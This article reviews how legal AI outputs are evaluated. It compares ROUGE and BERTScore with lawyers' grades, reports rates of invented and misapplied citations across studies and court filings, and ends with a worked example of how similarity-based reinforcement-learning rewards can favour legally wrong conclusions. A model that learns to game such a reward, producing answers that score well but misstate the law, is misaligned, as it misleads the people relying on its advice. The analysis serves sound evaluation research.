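*CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models write legal analyses that cite earlier American cases. The study allows ROUGE to be compared with rates of unsupported citations instead of grades. Nagl reports that the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but ROUGE still works the same way.

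*CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) compares two models' summaries of US Supreme Court opinions, using as references the official summaries, called syllabuses, that the Court publishes with each opinion. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on several thousand syllabuses and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had no such training. The trained Mistral scored higher on ROUGE-1 (0.481 against 0.451) and slightly higher on BERTScore (0.651 against 0.646).

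Second- and third-year law students then ranked five summaries of the opinion in each of 33 cases: the official syllabus and summaries from GPT-4, Mistral, Westlaw (a commercial legal database) and Oyez (a public website). The students most often preferred GPT-4's. They found at least one factual error in about 20% of Mistral's summaries, such as a wrong citation or a wrong lower-court outcome, while GPT-4 made about as few errors as the official syllabuses. Training on syllabuses had taught Mistral to imitate their style, which raised its similarity scores without making its facts reliable.

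In this test, ROUGE-L agreed best with the students' rankings on legal style, where the rank correlation was 0.47. But a summary with excellent legal style can still misreport who won the case.

The students also ranked GPT-4's summaries above the official syllabuses on most criteria, though not on factual correctness. A syllabus compared with itself gets a perfect similarity score, so any summary that improves on it must score lower.

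In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025), lawyers assessed errors in legal reasoning separately. The task was to write a judgment's guiding principles, the short statements of law that Germany's Federal Court of Justice often places before its decisions. Five legal professionals compared three systems' output with the court's own text for 60 judgments, with three reviewers for each judgment. One system, LexRank, copies two sentences from the judgment. The other two are versions of a language model, one of which had the names of laws, courts and other legal entities marked in its input.

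| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Covers at least three quarters of the court's points | No error in legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank | 0.260 | 0.646 | 17% | 85% |
| Language model | 0.300 | 0.672 | 32% | 82% |
| Language model with marked entities | 0.305 | 0.675 | 42% | 80% |

Both similarity scores rank the systems in the same order as coverage and in the opposite order to correctness. The differences in correctness are too small to prove much, since 85% and 80% of 60 judgments are only three judgments apart. The gap in coverage is much larger, about 10 judgments compared with 25. So the scores seem to have measured how much of the court's text the system reproduced, which is weak evidence of whether the law was right. The reviewers also ignored errors in any passage that had no counterpart in the court's text, although they noticed that some summaries cited decisions that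 do not exist.

The lowest figure comes from a Romanian study that compared similarity scores with a language model's ratings, not lawyers' judgements. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) had six language models write the explanatory memorandum for each of 15 legislative proposals. Each model did this five times, giving 450 texts in total, and a language-model judge compared each text with the official memorandum. The judge's overall score had a correlation of −0.04 with cosine similarity and 0.42 with ROUGE-1. Cosine similarity ranked GPT-5-chat first of the six models and GPT-5-mini last, while the judge gave both an average of 4.63 out of 5.

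No lawyer graded these memoranda, and the judge had its own weaknesses. It never gave less than 3 points, and its scores correlated more strongly with the text's length in characters (0.56) than with ROUGE-1.

### Strong agreement on German exams and Korean statutes

Similarity scores do much better on German exam solutions. To test their language-model judge, Nagl and colleagues had people grade the 45 solutions in BenGER's separate set of 15 cases. Each case had three solutions, one written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by a language model. Three of five reviewers graded each solution out of 100 points without knowing its origin. The reviewers had roughly the training of a student near the first German state examination.

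The table shows how the scores correlated with these grades and with the judge's grades on BenGER's two larger collections. METEOR is another overlap score from machine translation, and MoverScore is an embedding score that measures how far one text's word vectors must move to match the other's.

| Score | Human grades, 45 exam solutions | Judge, about 7,000 exam solutions | Judge, about 6,400 short answers |
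|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 (22 solutions) | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 (15 solutions) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.32 (22 solutions) | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The first column is the best evidence that similarity can track legal quality. With 45 solutions, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.82, so there is a positive correlation even at the low end. The overlap scores also worked about equally well on solutions written by people and those written by models.

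The similarity scores even came close to the language-model judge in how well they correlated with the human grades. On the 30 solutions that people wrote, the judge had a correlation of 0.76 and BLEU had 0.70. On the 15 that models wrote, the judge had 0.64, BLEU 0.70 and METEOR 0.78. The figures for the models' solutions are very uncertain (the interval for 0.64 is about 0.19 to 0.87), but there is no sign in them that the judge ranked these solutions better. The judge's advantage is that it produces an actual grade, which on average almost exactly matched the human grade. BLEU gave the models' exam solutions average scores between 0.01 and 0.10, which can't be read as a pass or a fail.

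Agreement was much weaker on the short answers, which give a yes or no decision and a brief explanation for each of 531 questions about basic legal principles. No similarity score in the table had an agreement above 0.28. These figures measure agreement with the judge's grade, so they don't directly show what lawyers would have thought. But a wrong "yes" may remove most of an answer's value while changing only one word.

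Korean questions about statutes gave results in between. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has 226 questions that each require one to three provisions. In one, Person B forges an official certificate and Person A uses it to apply for a job. A full answer needs Article 225 of the Criminal Act, on forgery, and Article 229, which applies the same penalty to anyone who uses the document. The reference answers average 30 words.

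Two groups of annotators graded models' answers from 1 to 10 for relevance, correctness and completeness, with the provisions in front of them. Lee and colleagues had used law graduates and law students to correct the questions, but in-house annotators did this grading. The correlations with the average human grade were:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LF-Eval | 0.85 |
| Word-level F1 | 0.61 |
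| BLEU | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 |
| An earlier score for faithfulness | 0.07 |

Word-level F1 ignores word order and ROUGE-L does not, which may explain part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.32.

LF-Eval is the authors' own measure. It gives GPT-4o the question, the answer, the reference answer and the text of the provisions. GPT-4o must check whether the answer contradicts or omits anything in them, and deduct heavily if the legal conclusion differs. GPT-4o scores the answer ten times, and the program combines the scores, weighting each by the probability GPT-4o assigned to it.

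One question was when a buyer can issue an invoice by having the tax office confirm the purchase. The reference answer lists two requirements, supporting documents and a transaction of at least 50,000 won. The model's answer correctly mentioned the tax office but left out both requirements and gave different conditions, such as the seller's bankruptcy. It scored 2.5 out of 10 on LF-Eval.

LF-Eval had an advantage because it received much the same instructions and material as the annotators, including the provisions. The provisions alone don't guarantee close agreement with them, since the earlier faithfulness score also relies on a language model and reached only 0.07. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their more detailed and stricter instructions.

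### How a high correlation can miss every fatal error

Even a very high correlation doesn't show that a score detects invalid law. Suppose a lawyer grades ten answers to tenants' questions. They come in five pairs, and the two answers in a pair are almost identical, except that one bases its conclusion on a section that does not exist. Replacing a section number hardly changes the wording, so both get the same ROUGE-1 after rounding. The lawyer deducts 20 points for the invented section. The numbers are made up:

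| ROUGE-1 of both answers | Grade of the valid answer | Grade of the answer with the invented section |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 45 | 25 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.60 | 75 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 90 | 70 |

Across the ten answers, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and the grade is 0.90, which is higher than any correlation with human grades in the studies above. But ROUGE-1 gives no indication of which answer in a pair is invalid. If a developer accepts every answer with a ROUGE-1 of at least 0.60, two of the four accepted answers will rely on a section that doesn't exist.

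The correlation is high because the grades vary mostly with how complete the answers are, which ROUGE-1 tracks perfectly in this example. LexFlip tests the opposite case, using edited sentences that differ from the originals only in the legal error.

A stricter lawyer might give zero to any answer that relies on an invented section. The correlation would then fall from 0.90 to 0.32, although the answers and their ROUGE-1 scores would not change. A published correlation depends partly on how the graders penalise a fatal error. The rubric in Nagl and colleagues' paper gives 10 of its 100 points for citing the right legal basis and 20 for the correct result. A solution that cites the wrong provision can lose points under other headings too, but a solution with a fatal error can still earn a respectable grade.

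A correlation also doesn't show whether the marks are at the right level. As Nagl points out, if a grader's marks are all three points too high, they still correlate perfectly with the correct marks. This error doesn't change a ranking, but it can turn a fail into a pass.

### Why the studies reach such different results

#### The range of quality

The invented answers also show why the correlation depends on which answers are sampled. If the sample contains only the two best pairs, the correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.60. The scoring method is the same, but the remaining answers differ less in completeness, so the invented sections account for more of the variation in their grades.

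In the study by Nagl and colleagues, human graders gave exam solutions by Llama 4, the weakest model, an average of 20 points out of 100, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro an average of 76. A score can tell solutions this different apart fairly easily. The students in Heddaya and colleagues had a harder comparison, since three of their five summaries came from professional or public sources and the other two from models that write fluently. In the Romanian study, the judge's averages for the three best models differed by only 0.01 points.

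The solutions vary in quality partly because they vary in length. Llama 4's exam solutions averaged 691 words and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 2,012. A solution that leaves out half the issues loses points, and its similarity score also falls because it lacks the words the reference uses to discuss them. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length, the correlations between similarity scores and human grades weakened but did not disappear.

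#### Fixed forms and shared citations

German exam solutions follow a strict pattern, which Nagl and colleagues think explains why overlap scores work well on them. The reference and a good solution both go through the same four steps for each claim and must name the provisions on which the claim rests. A solution that argues from entirely different provisions will lack words that the reference repeats many times, such as the section numbers and related legal terms, so its lower overlap reflects a real legal difference.

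The same mechanism offers little protection against a single wrong section in an otherwise good solution. It also works less well for types of writing that give the writer more freedom. A press release can explain the same judgment in many ways, and two lawyers summarizing the same long opinion may choose different parts of it.

#### Ranking systems instead of grading answers

Similarity scores agree more closely with the judge when researchers average them over many answers. On the published exam cases, BERTScore's correlation with the judge was 0.37 for individual solutions. But when Nagl and colleagues ranked the 12 models by average BERTScore, the ranking's correlation with the judge's was 0.97.

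Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's true quality and a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error in the average of $n$ independent answers then has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging over 581 cases shrinks the error by a factor of about 24, so a score that is nearly useless for judging a single answer can still rank models well.

Of the 12 models in Nagl and colleagues' tables, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average ROUGE and BERTScore on the short answers, but the judge ranked it third. Llama 4 had the highest average on both metrics, but the judge ranked it ninth. Sonnet wrote the longest answers, averaging 167 words against 86 for Llama 4, so they probably contained more words that were not in the short references. Sonnet scored highest on METEOR, which gives more weight to recall. Averaging over more questions would not have corrected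 this, because averaging only removes errors that go in different directions, and the difference in style affects every answer in the same direction.

#### Graders who use the same reference

A similarity score and a human grader can also agree because both rely on the same reference solution. The human reviewers in BenGER used a rubric based on it, so Nagl and colleagues expect any valid grader's marks to correlate somewhat with the overlap scores. A reviewer can easily tick off each point in a solution that follows the reference's reasoning, and such a solution also shares more of the reference's words.

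Nagl and colleagues checked whether their language-model judge was biased towards text that resembles the reference. They subtracted the human grade from the judge's grade and correlated the difference with each overlap score. The correlations were between −0.43 and −0.54, so the judge gave solutions with high overlap less credit than the human reviewers did. This is evidence against a bias specific to the judge, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right to give these solutions more credit or were influenced by familiar wording.

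The law students in Heddaya and colleagues, by contrast, read the court's opinion and ranked five candidate summaries, without knowing which one was the official syllabus. They therefore gave a summary no credit just for resembling the syllabus, which may be one reason the scores agreed so poorly with their rankings. Their position was also closer to that of a client, who needs legally correct advice and has no reference answer to compare it with.

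### How far do lawyers agree with each other?

No score can agree perfectly with graders who disagree with each other. In the study by Nagl and colleagues, each of the 45 exam solutions received three grades on a 100-point scale, and the highest and lowest differed by 23.9 points on average. The pass mark is 50, so a solution with grades near that mark could easily pass with one reviewer and fail with another.

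Statisticians describe such agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the grades comes from real differences between the solutions and not from the reviewers. It was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the reliability of the grades is $\rho$, a standard result from test theory puts the highest correlation that even a perfect score can expect at about

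$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\rho}$$

Because of reviewer error, the highest correlation a score can be expected to reach is 0.79 with one reviewer's grades and 0.92 with the average of three. BLEU's correlation of 0.70 should therefore be compared with 0.92, not 1. Dividing 0.70 by 0.92 gives 0.76, a rough estimate of BLEU's correlation with grades free of reviewer error.

The ceiling that noisy grading puts on correlations does not explain the weakest results. Suppose BERTScore's true correlation with the quality of legal summaries were 0.7, and noisy grading alone had reduced it to 0.07. The reliability of the grades would then have to be $(0.07/0.7)^2$, or 0.01, which means that the experts' scores were almost pure noise. Nagl notes that the studies of Swiss headnotes and German press releases did not report how far the experts agreed, so nobody can calculate a ceiling for them.

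Large disagreements between graders are normal in law. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. One lawyer's grades are therefore a rather unreliable standard for evaluating a similarity score.

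Lawyers can find it especially hard to agree on whether a text contains a legal error. In a separate trial on 100 judgments, Steffes and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among their reviewers, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 on whether a summary covered most of the court's points, but only 0.28 on whether its legal reasoning was free of errors. Some summaries were so imprecise that one reviewer read them as correct and another as wrong. Steffes and colleagues also suspect that reviewers missed errors in specialized fields they did not know well.

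If the graders miss an error, a similarity score that doesn't penalise it will appear to agree with them. But many of these errors are factual, and anyone can check them by looking up whether a section exists.

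## How often do models give plausible answers that are legally wrong?

When 15 language models answered questions about Colombian law, almost half of the provisions they cited were real but did not support the claim, and fewer than 2% did not exist. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures alongside similarity scores for the same models, so readers can see how much of the problem the scores detected.

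### A test of 15 models on Colombian law

Law students and the project's legal team wrote the 1,042 questions, and three specialized evaluators reviewed them. Of the questions, 305 are multiple-choice with four options. The other 737 ask for free text, usually a short answer but in 55 cases a full legal analysis. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but not the stronger models that came out later in 2026. The tested models could not search the internet or a legal database, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

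On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 0.577 for Cohere's Command R to 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random guessing would score 0.25. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so asking more models didn't help much. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

To find out what was wrong with the free-text answers, Manrique and colleagues took 350 of the questions and had GPT-5.4 act as a language-model judge. It sorted every cited provision that had an identifying number into three groups:

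| Label | Meaning | Share of 5,140 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The provision exists and supports the claim | 53.2% |
| Wrong | The provision exists but does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| Non-existent | There is no such provision | 1.6% |

That makes roughly 2,300 misapplied provisions and 80 fabricated ones, a ratio of about 28 to 1. GPT-5.4's citations were correct 90.3% of the time, compared with only 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, an open model from Nvidia. Amazon's Nova Lite fabricated the most (5.8%), followed by Nemotron (4.9%).

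The figure for GPT-5.4 is less certain than the others because GPT-5.4 was also the judge. If it gets wrong which article contains a rule, it may make the same mistake when it checks its own answer. Manrique and colleagues checked the judge's overall grades for favoritism and found that it was harsher on its own answers. On a five-point scale, it graded them 0.70 points lower than human graders did, and graded other models' answers 0.48 points lower on average. That comparison did not cover the citation labels.

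The models did worst on exact facts. For example, the 15 models averaged 0.09 out of 1 for correctness on a question about which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The reference answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, and an answer that named Article 27 of the same law would differ from it by only one digit.

### What the similarity scores showed

The models' average BERTScores on the free-text questions all fell between 0.699 and 0.717. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model, both scored 0.712, although Gemini's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 0.905 and Qwen's was 0.672. The averages are probably this close partly because raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range.

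BERTScore and multiple-choice accuracy rank the models in a somewhat similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.66, calculated from the published averages. This fits the earlier finding that a weak score can rank models when it is averaged over many answers. But a BERTScore of 0.712 doesn't show whether a model gets a third of its answers wrong or a tenth.

Manrique and colleagues also used a language model to rate how directly each answer addressed the question. This rating is a fair measure of what makes an answer look plausible, though it is not a similarity score because it needs no reference answer. All the models scored well, averaging between 0.73 and 0.82. Across all 11,055 answers, the correlation between these ratings and correctness was 0.08. A reader without legal training can usually tell whether an answer is on topic, but in this test that was almost no help in judging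 whether it was correct.

The study's main measure of correctness has a similarity score built into it. Manrique and colleagues used a standard software package, RAGAS, which combines two numbers:

$$\text{correctness}=0.75\,F+0.25\,s$$

Here $F$ is an F1 score based on a language model's comparison of the answer's factual claims with those in the reference answer, and $s$ is an embedding score. An answer on the right topic with an $s$ of 0.8 still gets 0.20 if every claim in it is false. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.451, which would mean an $F$ of only about 0.33 if $s$ were also 0.8.

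The answers were also more uneven than the averages show. Of the free-text answers, 39.2% scored below 0.3 for correctness and only 5.9% scored above 0.7.

### How the judge compared with lawyers

A legal expert and two law students rescored 323 of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts or the models' names. The students looked up each cited provision. For answers that cited any law, the team and the judge agreed 91% of the time on whether the answer contained a wrong or invented citation. The judge never flagged an answer whose citations the team found correct, so every disagreement was an error the judge missed. The true share of correct citations may therefore be a little below 53.2%.

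This check did not separate wrong citations from invented ones. It supports the overall error rate better than the ratio of 28 to 1.

The judge was too strict about overall quality, giving the answers an average of 2.32 points out of 5, compared with 2.85 from the human team. They differed much more on usefulness to a practicing lawyer. The judge rated 8.8% of answers useful, and the team rated 41.8% useful. They ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.88. Lawyers can evidently use many flawed answers, perhaps because they can correct a wrong article number themselves, which a tenant asking about her heating usually can't do.

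### Earlier American studies

The most often quoted figures are much older. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. None of the models could search. The easier questions asked which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, and the harder ones asked what the case held.

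Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "hallucination", the usual word for false output from a language model. An answer can contradict the user's prompt, for instance by misdescribing a judgment the user pasted in. It can depart from the model's training data, which may be useful when a lawyer wants a new argument. Or it can contradict the facts of the world, for instance by misstating the law. The study measured only this third kind.

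For nine of the 14 types of question, the researchers could compare the answers with published records. They counted any mismatch as an error, but not a refusal to answer. GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The other five types had no such records, so they asked each question twice and counted an error only if the two answers contradicted each other. This gives a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same false answer.

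These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the cases, so the model had to answer questions about obscure ones. A model writing a legal memo can stick to famous cases.

Legal publishers responded to the problem with tools that search a legal database before they answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of them: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They counted an answer as hallucinated in two situations:

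- The answer is incorrect, meaning that it contains a false statement.
- The answer is misgrounded, meaning that it is true but cites a source that does not support it. Their example is an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

A correct answer with no citation for its main claims counted as incomplete, and so did a refusal.

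In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which could not search, hallucinated on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI's low rate makes it look more reliable than it was, since 62% of its answers were incomplete. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

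LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues reply that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. In one of their examples, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* as establishing a rule about loan collateral. The case is real, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

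### Newer models and tools

Magesh and colleagues collected their answers between March and May 2024, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results because the products have changed. Errors still occur, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, another Westlaw tool. A public defender in an interview study, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), described asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The tools would give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a case that didn't say what they claimed. These two examples don't show how often such errors occur.

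Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of general-purpose ChatGPT models the same 92 requests to draft legal documents. They describe no search tool for this test. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as an error if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The error rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check. Liu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they did not count real cases that fail to support the claims they are cited for.

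*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a Thai benchmark that includes the most recent models, tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and checked each cited section against a database of Thai statutes. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Some small open models did far worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited, in most cases by naming a law that does not exist.

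A search tool brought the rate to zero or nearly zero for all 13 commercial models. It didn't help several of the small models, because they rarely or never used it.

Even so, the best models got a good deal wrong. Three language-model judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' marking scheme, and the highest average with search was 7.78, for Claude Fable 5.1. In another condition, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave each model the exact sections the court had relied on. With these sections, the commercial models still reached a different verdict from the court's in 8% to 28% of their answers, depending on the model.

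### Is misapplied law more common than invented law?

The Colombian ratio of 28 to 1 is hard to compare with results from other studies. The survey *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that the studies measure different tasks, and most of them don't count the two kinds of error separately. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), for example, an annotator checked every law and precedent in models' exam essays. A reference counted as an error if it matched no real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the source.

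| Study | Models | Invented law | Real law, wrongly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues | 15 models, no search | 1.6% of provisions | 45.2% of provisions |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 13 commercial models, with search | 0% or nearly 0% of sections | At most 39% to 64% of sections, depending on the model |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, no search tool described | 6.57% of cases, including mismatched names | Not counted |
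| Magesh and colleagues | Three research tools, with search | Counted together: 17% to 33% of answers | Counted together |
| *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* | Several models, including OpenAI's o3, some with the text of the law | Counted together: 14.8% of laws, 66.9% of precedents | Counted together |

The Thai figure of 39% to 64% is the share of cited sections that the court did not rely on. Many of these citations were probably harmless. Answers that cited all of the court's sections and at least as many others still earned better grades than the same model's average, and 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the error rate. But the models cited almost no invented sections, so even a small share of misapplied sections would make misapplication the more common error.

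Magesh and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers by type, but they print 20 of them in full or in part. All 20 concern real cases, statutes or articles, although in one the tool made up a paragraph of a real bankruptcy rule. They chose these examples to illustrate the errors, so the count is only weak evidence of how common each type is.

The pattern does not hold for the weakest models. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invents 53.0% of its citations, so misapplied sections cannot outnumber invented ones. The pattern probably doesn't hold for case law either, since references to precedents in the Japanese results were wrong more than four times as often as references to laws.

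Models might invent statute sections less often than cases because sections have consecutive numbers, so a wrong guess usually lands on a section that exists. In a tenancy act with 60 sections, a model that picked a number from 1 to 60 at random would never cite a nonexistent section, but it would cite the wrong one 59 times out of 60. An American case citation combines the parties' names with a volume and a page, and a guess at all of these will almost never match a real case. A low rate of invented sections is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the law.

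Measured rates of invented law also depend on the list used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same answers from four systems against two copies of a national register of laws, built from the same source ten weeks apart. The measured rate was between 15% and 21% with the first copy and between 0.1% and 1.1% with the second, because the first copy was incomplete and made real provisions look invented. Akarajaradwong and colleagues avoided much of this problem by leaving out any citation they could not settle using their database.

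#### Real law from the wrong year

The rates in the table do not separately count answers that rely on a real, relevant provision from the wrong version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues give the example of a Thai woman who died insured but without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applies the current text to this case will produce the wrong answer, that the sister is entitled to the money, while citing the correct section number.

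The researchers gave 13 open models either the old or the current version of the right sections. The current text lowered the grade by 0.45 points out of 10 when the amendment had changed the rule at issue, but did not lower it when only the wording had changed. The match between the model's citations and the court's hardly changed in either case, so checking section numbers would have missed the problem.

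They also measured how much of the text each amendment had changed, using shared sequences of three characters. Changes of wording did not lower scores even when they were large, while changes of the rule lowered scores by 0.21 points even when they were smaller than the median amendment. For example, one amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed a protection that had also covered section 114. Larger amendments tended to lower scores more overall, with a rank correlation of 0.35, so the amount of changed text is only a weak indicator of the legal effect.

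### Errors that reach the courts

Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI, so filings can't be used to estimate how often models make mistakes. But some filings contain invalid legal text that got past people with strong reasons to check it.

At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented material, about 90% of them from that year. The count came from researcher Damien Charlotin's database. By June 2026, Liu and colleagues had combined his data with their own and identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that the documented cases also include judges' own orders.

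*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 entries on 28 October. He classifies 64% of them as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones.

A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a made-up case to the High Court, according to a Guardian report of 3 November 2026 quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*. The Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

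Such lists probably understate the share of misapplied law, because an opponent can find out with one search that a case is invented, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. Charlotin records the two kinds of error separately. His entry for a British immigration case from November 2025, in which a lawyer had apparently used AI, lists one fabricated precedent and four misrepresented ones.

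## What happens when a model is trained to raise a similarity score?

Developers also use similarity scores to train models through reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model writes one or more answers, a program gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about how good an answer is, so training does not correct an error that leaves the reward unchanged.

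Training can even reinforce such an error. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

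In the two 200-word answers about the broken heating, the one with the fabricated citation had a ROUGE-1 of 0.995, and the valid one had 0.80. If ROUGE-1 is the reward and these two answers are the whole group, the first gets an advantage of +1 and the second gets −1. The update makes the model more likely to produce the fabricated citation and less likely to produce the valid answer.

Real groups are larger, often eight or ten answers. The model can't copy the reference because it doesn't see it while writing. But it can learn the usual style of reference answers, as Mistral did with Supreme Court syllabuses.

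Summarization researchers have tried using similarity scores as training rewards. *RewardsOfSum* (2021) concludes that ROUGE, though commonly used in evaluation, "does not easily translate into improved performance" as a reward.

### SyLeR's reward, step by step

SyLeR, the system presented in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, is a clear legal example. It answers questions in the form of a legal syllogism. The Chinese version works in three steps:

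1. A search program finds the statute whose embedding is closest to the question, then the three closest precedents among the cases linked to that statute. The collection holds 54,114 statutes and 435,579 cases.
2. GPT-4o writes ten syllogisms for each training question, using the retrieved law and the reference answer. The model learns to imitate them.
3. The model writes its own syllogisms, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise their reward.

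An answer that isn't a syllogism gets a reward of zero. Any other answer gets

$$r=\tfrac12\,\text{sim}(M,l)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\text{sim}(M,c_i)+\text{sim}(m,x)+\text{ROUGE}(\hat y,y)$$

where $M$ is the major premise, $l$ the retrieved statute, $c_i$ the three precedents, $m$ the minor premise, $x$ the question, $\hat y$ the model's conclusion and $y$ the reference answer. The function sim is the Sentence-BERT cosine. The last term combines ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, and puts the result through an exponential. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its state after step 2.

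Each term in the reward formula compares one part of the answer with some other text, and none compares the parts with each other. The reward therefore does not measure whether the facts meet the statute's conditions or whether the conclusion follows. The formula also uses the retrieved statute as a reference whether or not it applies. If the search returns a provision on commercial leases for a question about a flat, the model gets a higher reward for restating that provision.

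Suppose a model answers the tenant's question with premises that nearly copy section 14 and her facts. In this example, which uses invented similarities, the major premise has a similarity of 0.90 with the statute and an average of 0.70 with the precedents, and the minor premise has a similarity of 0.95 with the question. The premises add ½ × 0.90 + ½ × 0.70 + 0.95 = 1.75 to the score, whatever the conclusion is. The reference answer is "The tenant may reduce the rent until the landlord repairs the heating." For the last term, the table uses the plain average of the three ROUGE scores, without the exponential.

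| Conclusion | Correct in law? | ROUGE term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant may reduce the rent until the landlord repairs the heating | Yes | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| The tenant may *not* reduce the rent until the landlord repairs the heating | No | 0.96 | 2.71 |
| She is entitled to pay less until the heating works again | Yes | 0.23 | 1.98 |
| She owes the full rent | No | 0.13 | 1.88 |

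The answer that denies the tenant her right receives 98% of the full reward. Even the blunt answer "She owes the full rent" receives 68%, nearly as much as the 72% for the correct conclusion in different words.

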